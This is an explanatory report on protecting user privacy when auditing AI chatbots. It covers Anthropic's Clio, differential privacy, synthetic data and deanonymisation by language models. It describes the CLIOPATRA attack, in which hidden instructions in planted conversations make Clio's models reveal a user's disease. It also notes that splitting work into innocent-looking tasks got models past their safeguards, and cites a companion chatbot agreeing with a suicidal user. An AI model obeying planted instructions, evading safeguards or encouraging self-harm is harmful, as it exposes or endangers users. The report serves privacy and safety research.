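| Detect when a language model is lying | The first hidden layer added 0.13 on average, and each further layer 0.01 or less | Going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts added about 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them |

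Restricted access made little difference when the auditor wanted an average, because the model's answers already contained most of the information the auditor needed. For detecting lies, extra data almost made up for restricted access. The auditor scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to hidden layers, compared with 0.92 with 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer. With 3,000 transcripts and access to one hidden layer, it scored 0.98.

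However, the lie detectors learned to recognise one kind of lie, in which the model had been instructed to deceive. With full access and all the data, they scored 0.99 on that kind of lie but averaged only 0.67 on others. For some kinds of lies, more access made the results worse. The models in the first two tasks were also tiny classifiers trained on artificial data, so the exact figures may not apply to a commercial chatbot.

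An auditor who sees only a model's answers cannot tell when a developer has substituted the response to another query. If an enclave produced a signed report showing which model and code generated each answer, the auditor could detect that fraud without access to the hidden layers. An enclave could also run a lie detector on the hidden layers and release only its score, giving the auditor the benefit of access without revealing how the model works.

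Goyal and colleagues varied access to models but not to user logs, so their results cannot show how many harmful conversations an auditor would miss if it had to rely on software to read them. They say their method could be extended to logs. A researcher could give one team the full conversations of people who had consented and another only remote queries, then compare how many harmful conversations each found.

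## How are transcripts turned into totals that protect individual users?

An auditor who cannot share the conversations can still publish figures about them, such as how many users asked for medical advice. Someone must first turn the text into those figures, and even a figure can identify a person. AI companies have mostly relied on practical precautions, such as deleting names and leaving out small groups. Differential privacy, which LinkedIn required for outside researchers' queries, instead adds random noise to each figure.

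### Anthropic's Clio

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to find out what people use Claude for without having employees read their conversations. Clio works in stages:

1. A small language model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user asked for. Its instructions tell it to leave out names, places and other identifying details.
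2. A second model converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. An algorithm then groups similar answers into clusters.
3. Clio drops any cluster that contains too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description, again without identifying details.
5. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains private information.

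An analyst sees the descriptions and the size of each cluster, but no conversations. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

To test accuracy, Anthropic gave Clio 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics. Clio placed 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. To test privacy, Anthropic analysed 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final clusters. Its definition of "private" was broad enough to cover anything pointing to a village of 100 people or a business of 15. The test covered only accidental leaks, not deliberate attempts to cause them.

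Tamkin and colleagues thought formal guarantees would be hard to apply because Clio produces free text. They accepted that no precaution was perfect and used several in a row, so that a later one might catch what an earlier one missed.

Clio hides conversations from the analyst but not from Anthropic. The company used Clio to find a network of automated accounts producing spam, then banned those accounts. It could trace the accounts behind a cluster about self-harm in the same way.

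### Three outside studies

Anthropic later renamed the system Anthropic Insights and let outsiders use it. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes studies by groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, each covering about 250,000 conversations. The researchers wrote the questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers received only the resulting categories and their sizes. The Stanford group found that in over half of the conversations, people gave Claude work that affected others or was hard to undo.

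Anthropic could review the results for privacy, security, confidential information and accuracy, but had no other say in what the researchers published. Its staff read every cluster description before releasing it. They removed or altered less than 5% of the descriptions in each study and told the researchers why. They withheld descriptions of how users bypassed Claude's safeguards. Anthropic also passes clusters about rule-breaking to the team that enforces its rules, so a study of totals can still have consequences for users.

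Mistakes in the categories were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. The researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, the public collection of chats, where they could compare the answers with the text. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories when Anthropic applied them to Claude's users. Anthropic withheld all the results for one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that bad wording had distorted them.

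Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes a privacy test of the published clusters. A team at Imperial College London had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to identify users, but identified none. The team linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster.

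### Minimum group sizes

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum for Clio. It reports that OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT use published only results aggregated over 100 users. Unlike Clio, OpenAI's system described conversations using categories fixed in advance, which leave less room for personal details than descriptions written from scratch. After software had removed identifying details, five classifiers assigned each conversation to these categories, with up to 333 categories per classifier.

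Either minimum could hide the 12 users whom the companion chatbot encouraged to harm themselves. If every category needs 100 users, an auditor who finds 3 cases per 10,000 would have to examine about 333,000 users to expect enough cases to publish. Clio might also merge the 12 conversations with others, because Anthropic combines some clusters that are too small to release separately. But if the minimum applies to the whole group behind a rate, 12 out of 40,000 easily meets it. An auditor therefore needs to settle in advance whether the minimum applies to each category or to the whole group.

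Readers can sometimes work out a figure the publisher has suppressed. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% show medium, so the remaining conversation must show high frustration. Anthropic does not count this as a privacy harm unless it reveals something about an identifiable person, group or organisation.

### How an attacker can use the minimum

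A minimum group size protects people only if the other members of the group are genuine. Annamalai and colleagues designed an attack on Clio that fills a group with fake conversations. Suppose the attacker knows an acquaintance's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to find out what disease they have:

1. The attacker writes a conversation that mentions the age, gender and symptom, so that Clio is likely to group it with the acquaintance's.
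2. The attacker hides instructions in the text. They tell Clio's first model to copy the message unchanged, and the model that writes the description to include the disease.
3. If the minimum is 50, the attacker submits 49 copies. Clio drops the cluster unless at least one other conversation joins it.
4. The attacker looks for a published description that matches the acquaintance and reads off the disease.

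The researchers ran this attack on their own copy of Clio rather than Anthropic's live system. They mixed invented medical conversations with 1,000 real chats from WildChat, and let the attacker decline to answer when no description revealed a disease. With Clio built on the freely available Qwen models, the attacker answered in 65% of cases and was right 98.4% of the time. With Claude models, the attacker answered in 17% of cases and was always right. A language model that guessed from the age, gender and symptom alone was right 22% of the time.

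The attack became much less effective as the number of chats grew. With 100,000 chats and Claude models, it revealed the disease in 2% of cases, even though the attacker now knew five symptoms.

The researchers ran Clio's final privacy check on 163 descriptions from which they had extracted a disease. It flagged none of them and gave more than half the top privacy score. The checking model's stated reasons were that age and gender were common facts and that the descriptions contained no names, but it did not account for what the facts revealed in combination. Adding more checks of this kind may achieve little if they all miss such combinations.

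Anthropic considers planted conversations possible but impractical. It publishes the dates of a study only afterwards, so an attacker would not know when to act or what the researchers were asking. The fake conversations would also have to be picked in a random sample from a very large number of chats and then get past human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the outside researchers, or people they know, could know the dates and questions in advance. They also tested a version of the attack that disguises the disease in a harmless-looking sentence about writing a paper on covid-19. The Imperial College team worked only from published clusters, so its test does not settle whether planting conversations is practical.

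Random sampling seems a strong defence for a service as large as Claude, since an attack also depends on the victim's conversation being in the sample. It would offer little protection if an auditor processed every conversation from a small companion chatbot.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much the published figures can depend on any one person. Let D and D′ be two sets of records that are identical except that one includes a particular person and the other does not. Let M be the procedure that produces the figures, including its random noise, and let E be any set of possible results. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition, which must hold for every such pair and every E:

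Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. If ε is close to 0, e^ε is close to 1, and the results are almost equally likely whether or not the person is in the data. δ (delta) is a small extra allowance, often around one in a million. It is 0 for the noise in the example below.

Suppose a neighbour thinks there is a 10% chance that you are among the users the chatbot harmed, and already knows about everyone else in the sample. The published count can multiply the neighbour's odds by at most e^ε. At ε = 0.1, the neighbour's estimate can rise from 10% to about 11%. At ε = 1, it can rise to 23%, and at ε = 10 to more than 99.9%, which is hardly any protection.

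### Adding noise to the 12 cases

To publish the number of harmed users, the auditor can draw a random number from a Laplace distribution and add it to the true count. This distribution is symmetrical around zero and makes large values rare. If each user counts only once, adding or removing one person changes the true count by at most 1, and the noise then needs a scale of 1/ε. The chance that it exceeds t in either direction is:

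Pr(|noise| > t) = e^(−εt)

Setting this to 5% gives t = ln(20)/ε, or about 3/ε.

| ε | 95% of the noise falls within | Published figure if the true count is 12 | Published figure if the true count is 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±3 | 9 to 15 | 2,997 to 3,003 |
| 0.1 | ±30 | −18 to 42 | 2,970 to 3,030 |

At ε = 1, the noise increases the standard error the auditor already had from sampling 40,000 users by about 8%, so the finding still holds. At ε = 0.1, the published figure would be 12 or more about 15% of the time even if the chatbot had harmed nobody, so it no longer supports the finding.

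The noise does not grow with the number of users, so a count of 3,000 barely changes at either setting. The auditor could therefore keep the stronger protection by examining more people. If the audit covered all ten million users, noise of ±30 would change the expected count of 3,000 cases by 1%. But this stronger protection from readers of the report would require the software to read all ten million users' conversations.

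This arithmetic depends on counting each user once. If the auditor counted harmful conversations instead, and one person could have up to 50, removing that person could change the count by 50. The noise would then have to be 50 times as large, or about ±150 at ε = 1. Counting users also requires someone to know which conversations belong to the same user, even if the auditor never finds out who that user is.

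### The privacy budget

Each new report about the same people reveals a little more about them. If an auditor published the count of 12 a hundred times, with fresh noise each time at ε = 1, a reader could almost certainly recover the exact number by averaging the hundred figures. The values of ε for successive reports therefore add up. The maximum total a data holder will allow is called the privacy budget.

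Monthly reports at ε = 1 would add up to ε = 12 over a year, which is too high to offer meaningful protection. To keep the year's total within 1, the auditor could use only 1/12 for each report. The noise would then be about ±36, which would hide the 12 cases in every report.

If auditors divide users into age groups and each person belongs to only one, publishing a count for every group uses no more of the privacy budget than publishing one count. Each group gets its own noise, though, which would obscure 12 cases spread over six groups even at ε = 1. Calculations on figures that are already noisy use none of the budget, so auditors can convert a count into a rate or replace a negative number with zero.

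Privacy loss also adds up across reports by different auditors if the reports concern the same people. An archive that served many auditors would have to track a single privacy budget for all of them, and an early study could use up that budget before anyone suspected the most important fault.

### Private summaries

Adding noise to a written description is harder than adding it to a number. Liu and colleagues, at Google, designed Urania as a differentially private alternative to Clio. Urania adds noise when it chooses cluster centres and again when it measures cluster sizes. A language model then chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and a model writes each cluster's description from the most frequent keywords alone. Because that model never sees the conversations, instructions hidden in them cannot make it copy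 out a user's words.

The descriptions lost a lot of detail as the protection increased. Without noise, Urania captured about 91% of the topics in a simplified version of Clio. It captured 72% with a little noise and 8% at the strictest setting. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even the strictest setting used a total ε of about 5, counting the separate amounts for clusters, sizes, keywords and the keyword list. That would let the neighbour's odds rise by a factor of almost 150.

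Language models that compared the two systems' descriptions preferred Urania's in 62% to 70% of cases. This preference is limited evidence of quality, because both systems averaged less than 1.4 out of 5 when a model scored how well they summarised the original conversations.

Annamalai and colleagues also tried their attack on Urania, using the list of possible diseases as its keywords. At ε = 25, between 15% and 51% of the diseases the attacker named were correct, depending on the language model. At ε = 50, the range was 58% to 100%. Both values of ε are far too high to give a useful guarantee, but the attack's lower accuracy at ε = 25 suggests that noise can help even without one.

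*CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Google system designed to keep more detail. A language model, rather than number-based clustering, proposes topics from keywords that are still frequent after the noise, then assigns each conversation to one. The system repeats this within each topic to find narrower ones. In tests at ε = 0.1, 1 and 10, Calliope outperformed Urania on several measures, including how well a reader could match a conversation to its cluster's description. It cost about $175 to run on a million short texts, compared with $40 for Urania.

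Under very strict settings, Calliope may have no keywords left. The model then generates topics from its general knowledge. An auditor who saw "self-harm" on such a list could not conclude that any user had discussed it, and would need to check the noisy count beside it.

Urania and the tested version of Calliope protect single conversations rather than whole users. If someone has 30 conversations, their protection can weaken from ε to 30ε. At ε = 0.1, the total is 3, which allows an observer's odds on a guess about that person to rise by a factor of up to about 20. People who talk to a companion chatbot every night would get the least protection, and auditors probably have the most reason to study them. Both papers say that protecting whole users needs further work.

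Google has started using these methods to study users of its own products. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) uses Urania, among other methods, to examine how people create and edit images with AI. No outside auditor appears to have used either system.

### Replacing stored records with synthetic data

An auditor who may want to test future versions of a model has a reason to keep users' records indefinitely. Yuan and Wang (2025), in *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, propose that the auditor use the records once to generate artificial ones with similar statistics, then discard the originals. Anyone who later broke into the auditor's computers would find only the artificial records. The auditor could also run unlimited tests on them without using more of the privacy budget, because the generator has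 already added the noise.

The method works on tables rather than conversations. The generator counts how often each value occurs, such as the number of women, and how often certain pairs of values occur together. It adds noise to these counts and creates artificial people who roughly match the noisy counts. Yuan and Wang used ε = 1 for the whole process.

The paper tested the method on three public datasets with five prediction models. For each model, it calculated six measures of unfairness on the real data and on 100 synthetic versions. The average difference between the two was below 0.1 for every model, and the paper concludes that synthetic data generally preserves fairness properties with reasonable accuracy.

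The individual results are much less reassuring. One model used US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The share of people it predicted to be high earners differed between women and men by 19.33 percentage points on the real data and 1.14 points on the synthetic data. An auditor who treated gaps above 0.1 as unfair would have failed this model on three of the six measures using the real data, but cleared it on all six using the synthetic data, where no gap exceeded 0.032.

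An average difference below 0.1 is a poor test when many of the real gaps are below 0.2. The generator also preserves only the strongest links between pairs of attributes, so it can lose a weaker link that matters for discrimination. Yuan and Wang report better accuracy when the auditor sets the generator to preserve the link between the protected attribute, such as sex, and the true outcome. The auditor therefore has to know what to look for before discarding the records. If a new question arises or the developer disputes a result, nobody can check the auditor's original records.

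This proposal has been tested on public data, but the paper does not report its use in a real audit. An auditor of the companion chatbot could apply it to a table with one row per user, showing age group, hours of use and whether the chatbot had encouraged self-harm. With only 12 positive cases, the links between encouragement of self-harm and the other columns would probably be too weak for the method to preserve.

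### What totals leave out

A total can be accurate and still omit what made a conversation dangerous. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, JMIR Mental Health, 2026) argues that a user may gradually become more certain of a false belief, sleep less and withdraw from other people, even though no single reply looks unsafe. It recommends that evaluators judge the whole dialogue and report when the first warning sign appeared, how the chatbot responded and whether its attempts to help continued.

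Most tests cover only a few turns, whereas harmful exchanges can run to hundreds of messages over days or weeks. Morrin and colleagues cite a 40-turn test in which OpenAI measured how well its models handled conversations about suicide and self-harm. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave desirable responses less often as conversations grew longer, while the October version was steadier. An overall pass rate could have hidden that decline.

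Summaries of transcripts can lose the order of events before anything is counted. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) reproduces Clio's instructions for describing a user's request, which set a limit of two sentences. A description that short might record that a user talked about suicide, but it is unlikely to show whether the chatbot offered help on the first evening or after three weeks of agreeing with the user.

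An auditor can preserve some of this information by counting different things. Morrin and colleagues suggest measuring how many turns pass before the first high-risk sign. An auditor could also publish how many users the chatbot offered help to before the harmful exchange, after it, or not at all. These figures describe the order of events without quoting anyone, but they split an already small number of cases into smaller groups.

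The total can also hide differences in severity. One of the 12 users may have received a single careless reply and ignored it, while another may have spent a month planning a suicide with the chatbot's encouragement, yet each adds 1 to the total. The auditor could grade the cases before counting them, but Morrin and colleagues warn that text alone doesn't reliably show a person's mental state. Two people can write similar messages while one is calm and the other is in crisis, and the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least.

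Automated descriptions can also overstate harm. Anthropic warns that its system tends to describe conversations in the worst light, partly because its instructions favour clear descriptions of harm. It may label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". Claude will also find a problem in every conversation if researchers ask it to name one, so Anthropic recommends allowing an answer such as "nothing notable". It strongly advises against using the open-ended clusters to measure how common a harm is.

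A small error rate hardly matters when counting common topics, but errors can outnumber the real cases of a rare one. In Anthropic's original checks, about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit the description of their cluster. That is 300 in every 10,000, compared with the 3 in 10,000 whom the companion chatbot harmed. The checks also covered only the topics of conversations, not Claude's judgements about users' emotions or the chatbot's behaviour, which an audit of self-harm would depend on.

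A system with fixed categories will also miss any fault its designers did not think of. Clio's open-ended clusters can reveal unexpected behaviour, but only if enough people encounter it to pass the minimum. Anthropic therefore recommends using fixed categories to measure how often something happens and open-ended clusters to understand what it involves. Neither would reliably reveal a new kind of harm that had affected only 12 people. To notice it, somebody would probably have to read conversations or hear from the users.

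Morrin and colleagues want patients to be able to donate transcripts with their consent, so that researchers can compare them with later hospital admissions and other health outcomes. This would require following the same people over time. Clio's outside studies avoided that by drawing a new random sample of conversations for each study. Anthropic says it would have to reassess the privacy risks if it ever supported such research.

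## When does an audit finding identify a person although the totals do not?

An auditor who has read users' conversations will usually want to describe some of them, because readers can't tell from a rate of 3 in 10,000 what the chatbot did. Such a description can identify a user even if none of the totals in the report do.

Safety findings are more likely to identify a person than figures on ordinary use. Millions of people ask chatbots for recipes, so a count of them identifies nobody. Serious harm is rare, and each fact the auditor adds about a case narrows the list of people it could describe. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) cites an estimate from 2000 that postcode, gender and date of birth together can single out about 87% of people in the United States.

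The details that make a case convincing are often the ones that identify someone. "A 16-year-old wrote to the chatbot every night for a month after her swimming club dropped her" is far more persuasive than "a distressed user received a harmful reply", but everyone at the club would know who she was.

Some readers also know part of the story already. A parent or flatmate may know that someone used the chatbot and went into hospital in March, and could learn the rest from the report. The developer may have the whole conversation.

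### A table with one person in a cell

The auditor of the companion chatbot found 12 harmed users in a random sample of 40,000 drawn from ten million, so each sampled user represents 250 users. If the report broke the cases down by age and town, the entry for under-18s in one small town might show two sampled users and one case.

A stranger would have difficulty identifying the person from this finding, because the two sampled users represent about 500 young users in the town and the case could be any of them. But a classmate who knows of only one local teenager treated for self-harm that spring can make a good guess. The classmate then learns that the teenager confided in a chatbot, and how it replied. The guess would be more likely to be right if the auditor had examined every user instead of a sample.

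Statisticians call a table entry that counts only a few people a small cell. The usual precaution is to withhold the number, but this fails if readers can work it out from the other figures. Larger cells can also expose people. If auditors report that all six users from a support group received harmful replies, anyone who knows that a person is one of those users learns that this person did.

The auditor can leave out the town and report the results by age group for the whole country. The audit would lose very little, since nobody suspects that the chatbot treats towns differently. Age matters much more, because whether the chatbot harms children may be the most important question in the audit.

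### Two reports and one school

Two reports that are harmless separately can expose someone when a reader subtracts one figure from the other, just as two harmless queries can. Suppose an auditor reports in March that it found 12 cases of harm among 40,000 chatbot users. A school then objects to the use of its pupils' data, and the auditor removes everyone who signed up with a school email address. In June, the auditor names the school and reports 11 cases among 39,998 users. Anyone with both reports can work out that the sample contained two pupils from that school and that the chatbot harmed one of them.

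Statisticians call this differencing. The size of the two groups does not protect the people left over. A rule that every published figure must cover at least ten cases would have allowed both reports.

A reviewer can check remote queries for figures that could identify someone when combined, but published reports may not get this check. The second figure may come from another auditor, a regulator or the developer itself. Timing can also point to a person. If a monthly count rises from 12 to 13 just after a local newspaper reports a death, readers may connect the death to the increase, rightly or wrongly.

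An auditor can keep a list of every figure it has published and check what readers could work out by subtraction if it published a new one. In June, the auditor could have left the school unnamed. It could also have kept the March figures and added that a small correction did not affect the conclusion, since the rate fell only from 3 to about 2.75 per 10,000. Differential privacy, which adds random noise to the figures, would also hide a difference of one.

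### Quotations the developer can search for

A quotation can identify a user to the developer even if the public cannot trace it. If the report quotes one of the 12 as writing that "the blue kayak is still on the roof", the developer can search its logs for those words and find the conversation, the account, and probably an email address and the user's other chats.

A quoted phrase can help identify a user even if it isn't unique. Suppose the developer stores 500 million conversations and the phrase occurs in one of every 10 million. A search would return about 50. If the report adds that the user was under 18, which is true of a tenth of users, and wrote in March, about 0.4 other conversations would fit (50 × 1/10 × 1/12), assuming these facts are unrelated, so the developer would probably have the right person.

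An audit finding that quotes only the chatbot's replies can still identify a user to the developer, which normally stores replies beside the prompts and can search for either. A reply of several sentences about one person's circumstances may be as distinctive as anything that person typed.

Investigators have already tried to identify a person from their prompts. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) discusses a US search warrant asking OpenAI to identify a ChatGPT user suspected of administering websites that hosted child sexual abuse material. According to Gizmodo, the suspect had disclosed some prompts and replies that seemed unrelated to the crimes, including a question about Sherlock Holmes meeting a Star Trek character. Anti-Corruption Report's *Gen AI Chats Becoming Evidence* calls the warrant the first known federal one to require such a "reverse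 search" from OpenAI.

The government has arrested a suspect. The arrest alone doesn't establish that the prompts led to him, but investigators evidently thought that a trivial question could be enough to identify someone. They needed a warrant because OpenAI had the logs, whereas a developer can search its own logs without one.

Users have reason to worry about what happens if they are identified. TechRadar's *You thought your ChatGPT conversations were private. The courts disagree* reports that a Florida woman faced charges after Anthropic's system flagged her Claude conversations for human review and the company contacted the police. She had reportedly used Claude like a diary. Anthropic found her through its own monitoring, but a quotation in an audit report could also lead a company's staff to a user's conversations.

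A search can find only what the developer still has. Tom's Guide's *Real people at AI companies may be reading your private chats* reports that OpenAI generally schedules deleted ChatGPT conversations for permanent removal within 30 days, unless it has de-identified them or must keep them for legal or security reasons. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) says that the 2025 court order to preserve consumer chats ended that September, but that the newspaper still wanted OpenAI to keep some data from April to September.

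An auditor working with donated chats could tell donors about this risk and delay publication so that those who want to delete their copies have time to do so. This would not help users whose conversations came from the developer's logs, because they don't know that an auditor has selected their conversations.

### How well language models identify people

Someone without the logs has to search the public web to identify a person, and language models have made this much easier. Researchers have tested the models on interviews that Anthropic released in December 2025. An AI interviewer had asked 1,250 professionals how they used AI at work, and Anthropic had removed some identifying details from the transcripts.

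Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, focused on the 125 scientists. One model picked out 24 interviews that mentioned published work. Another searched the web for publications that matched the projects described and rated its confidence in each match. Li checked the seven strongest matches by hand and accepted six. Some were theses, which have a single author, so they identify the interviewee. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. Li found that splitting the job into innocent-looking tasks could get around the models' safeguards.

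In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) ran their own attack on 33 of the scientists. They judged that it had identified nine correctly and two wrongly, and it gave no name for the other 22. Like Li, they had no list of participants to check against, so the true numbers could differ.

For a firmer test, the researchers chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose identities they knew because the users had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. After removing names, links and other direct identifiers, they gave a model a summary of each user's posts and let it search the web. The model named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, for $1 to $4 per person. These users had not tried to hide their identities, and the researchers acknowledge that most pseudonymous accounts would be harder to identify.

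Another of their experiments is closer to what a developer could do with a paraphrased case. The researchers divided Reddit users' comments into an earlier and a later set, separated by a year, and tried to match each earlier set to the right person among 10,000 candidates:

1. A model summarised the revealing details in each set of comments.
2. Software compared the summaries by meaning and found the 15 most similar candidates.
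3. A model chose the best of the 15.
4. Another model compared the proposed matches with one another and ranked them from most to least plausible.

When the researchers limited the matches they accepted so that 99% were correct, they still identified about a third of the users. An older method, which compared the forums people had posted in, identified almost nobody.

A developer would have an advantage over these researchers, because its logs would contain the conversation behind the paraphrase. But a paragraph in an audit report contains far less information than hundreds of comments, and matching depends heavily on how much information there is. In a related test on film discussions, Lermen and colleagues matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both sets of comments and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more, with 90% of the matches correct.

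Wen and Li extended the work on Anthropic's interviews to all 1,250 and found 43 matches (3.4%) that held up after several rounds of checking. Scientists who describe their papers seem to be unusually easy to find. Wen and Li then had a language model write 822 artificial interviews so that they could measure success against known answers. Each interview drew on public information about a real person who had answered questions on Reddit under their own identity.

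The best five of the 15 combinations of models and settings tested identified between 47% and 48.3% of the people. Three models could identify 15% to 28% without searching the web, using what they had learned in training. For the six strongest combinations that could search, 89% to 97% of the answers the model rated as highly confident were correct, so an attacker could discard most of the bad guesses by keeping only those answers.

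These people all had a public presence online, so the figures do not estimate the risk to an average chatbot user. Finding the right name was the hardest step. The best search retrieved it for only 53% of interviews, but once it appeared in the results, the models identified the person in 91% of cases. Having little online under her own name may keep a teenager fairly safe from a stranger using the web, but it does not protect her from a developer that can search her conversations directly.

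### What redaction filters miss

Auditors often rely on software to remove names before anyone reads a conversation. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media in September 2026 and based on leaked documents and real prompts, describes how OpenAI uses hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes in full, and rate the replies. The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI also tries to remove personal information first, but the company acknowledged that sensitive details can get through.

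OpenAI says its filter can miss "uncommon identifying information or content with personal significance in context", particularly in shorter conversations, according to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*. Some users had asked ChatGPT to keep what they wrote confidential.

The contractors also received a summary of the user's earlier activity. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this sometimes showed what the person had used the chatbot for and where they might live. Such a summary can help a reviewer judge a reply, but it may also restore background details that make someone recognisable. An auditor who asks for context along with filtered transcripts would face the same problem.

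OpenAI has released a version of its filter that looks for eight kinds of information: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. None covers a person's job, illness or family troubles. OpenAI warns that the filter "is not an anonymization tool" and recommends human review for sensitive material such as medical records.

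The filter found about 98% of the personal information in a standard test, but it is more likely to miss something in months of conversation than in a short message. If it missed 2% of identifiers at random, a chat history containing 50 of them would have a 64% chance of still containing at least one after filtering.

Wen and Li measured how much different kinds of editing protect people, using 143 of their artificial interviews and 12 combinations of models and settings. Each person had been identified by at least one combination before any editing, so the percentages are higher than they would be for typical interviews.

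| Editing | Average share identified | Share identified by the most successful combination |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Software masks names and similar details | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Software masks them, then a model paraphrases the text | 45.9% | 65.7% |
| A model trained on earlier attacks removes identifying passages | 35.1% | 55.9% |
| A model replaces identifying details with false ones | 34.2% | 56.6% |

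Masking names protected people the least because the remaining text still combined facts such as a job, a project and a period of time. Removing the passages that had helped earlier attackers worked much better, although it changed less than 3% of the text. Even so, the most successful attacker identified more than half of the people.

### People who never used the chatbot

Conversations with a companion chatbot often include details about other people, such as a husband's drinking, a daughter's eating disorder or a manager's affair. These people may not know that the conversation exists. A lawyer quoted by TechRadar points out that data protection law can cover them as well.

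People close to a user can also easily recognise the user's story. If a report says that a user's partner threw a phone into a canal during an argument, the partner will know who wrote it. The user may be in more danger from someone at home than from the developer or the public. An auditor should therefore ask who else was present at the events described, and leave out anything that only those people would know.

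Removing the user's identity doesn't necessarily protect other people mentioned in the conversation. A report that describes the user only as "a patient of the only psychiatrist on a small island" could still expose the psychiatrist to an unchecked accusation. The auditor knows only what the user typed, which may be mistaken or part of a story the user was making up with the chatbot.

### Employees in interviews and incident accounts

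An audit report may also identify the developer's staff. If it says that "an engineer on duty that night" saw warnings about the companion chatbot and asked for it to be turned off, the public cannot tell who this was, but the company can check the staff rota. In a team of four, a job title alone may identify someone.

Interview rules, such as those Apollo Research accepted at OpenAI, can make it easier to identify who said something. If the company approves only a few employees for interviews, any statement has few possible sources. If the auditor then asks the company to confirm a statement, the company learns what someone has disclosed, perhaps before the auditor has decided whether to publish it.

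In the Anthropic interviews that Li studied, some scientists had criticised colleagues or admitted a lack of confidence in their technical skills. Others described uses of AI that might break an employer's or a journal's rules. Li argues that exposure could damage their reputations and working relationships. Employees interviewed by an auditor about safety failures would probably make more serious criticisms, and their employer would be among the first readers.

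An auditor can protect a source by relying on a document that many employees could have seen, or by waiting until several people have said the same thing. Neither is possible if only one person knows about a failure. The auditor then has to ask that person whether they accept the risk of being identified, preferably before showing the developer a draft.

### What each remedy costs

Suppose the auditor's first draft describes one of the 12 users like this:

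> A 16-year-old in a coastal town wrote to the chatbot every night for a month after her swimming club dropped her. When she said nobody would miss her, it replied, "Maybe they have already moved on."

A safer version might read:

> A user under 18 wrote to the chatbot repeatedly over several weeks after a personal disappointment. When the user expressed hopelessness, the chatbot agreed and did not suggest any source of help.

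The safer version removes the town, the club, the exact age and the quotation. It keeps the details that matter most to the finding: the length of the exchange, the user's vulnerability and the chatbot's failure to offer help. But readers can no longer judge whether the chatbot "agreed" or was clumsily expressing sympathy.

Paraphrase prevents a developer from finding a passage by its exact words, but the developer can also search by meaning, as Lermen and colleagues did with Reddit comments. Paraphrase does the most harm when the finding depends on tone, since a few words may separate encouragement from a failed attempt at comfort. The auditor can reduce this harm by marking paraphrases clearly, as the investigators at OpenAI did, and by having a second person compare each one with the original.

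**Coarser detail** replaces an age with an age group, a town with a country, or a date with a season. Often nothing useful is lost, because many details in a case have no bearing on the fault, but the loss is serious when they do. If the chatbot behaved badly only after a particular update, a report that gives only the season may hide the cause. The auditor could give the model version instead of the date, but the developer could then still work out roughly which weeks to search.

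**Composite cases** combine several users into one, so no case in the report matches a single user's record. But the sequence of events it describes did not happen to any real person. A composite could join one user's long history to another user's harmful reply and suggest that the first led to the second, and the developer could fairly call that an invention. With only 12 cases, the auditor may also have too few similar ones to combine. A distinctive detail in the composite would still identify the person it came from.

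Replacing facts with false ones has a similar drawback. Wen and Li found that it blocked every attacker for 44 of the 143 interviews, but some models attributed the contradictions to transcription errors and identified the person anyway. False details can also direct suspicion at someone else who fits them. Readers expect the facts in an audit report to be true, so changing them seems hard to justify unless the auditors state plainly that they have done so.

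Quoting users with their consent preserves their exact words, so it loses the least evidence in any single case. However, selection bias may make the published cases unrepresentative of all 12. A user also cannot consent on behalf of a partner or child mentioned in the conversation.

Consent also needs to be specific. Anthropic told Li that its interviewees had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that its redactions were "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Yet the script for its general workforce interviews included an assurance that nothing people shared would be "personally attributed" to them. Someone who heard that might reasonably have expected anonymity. Li also warns that the risk of identification grows as new information appears online and models improve, while a published quotation stays public. An auditor should show the user the exact passage and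 explain that the developer could search for it.

If the records came from the developer's logs, the auditor cannot ask the 12 users for consent directly. Asking the developer to forward 12 messages would reveal to the developer who they are. The auditor could send the same invitation to 1,000 people, including the 12, but a developer that knew what kind of harm the audit concerned could search those 1,000 accounts for it. Getting consent is therefore much more practical when users donated their conversations.

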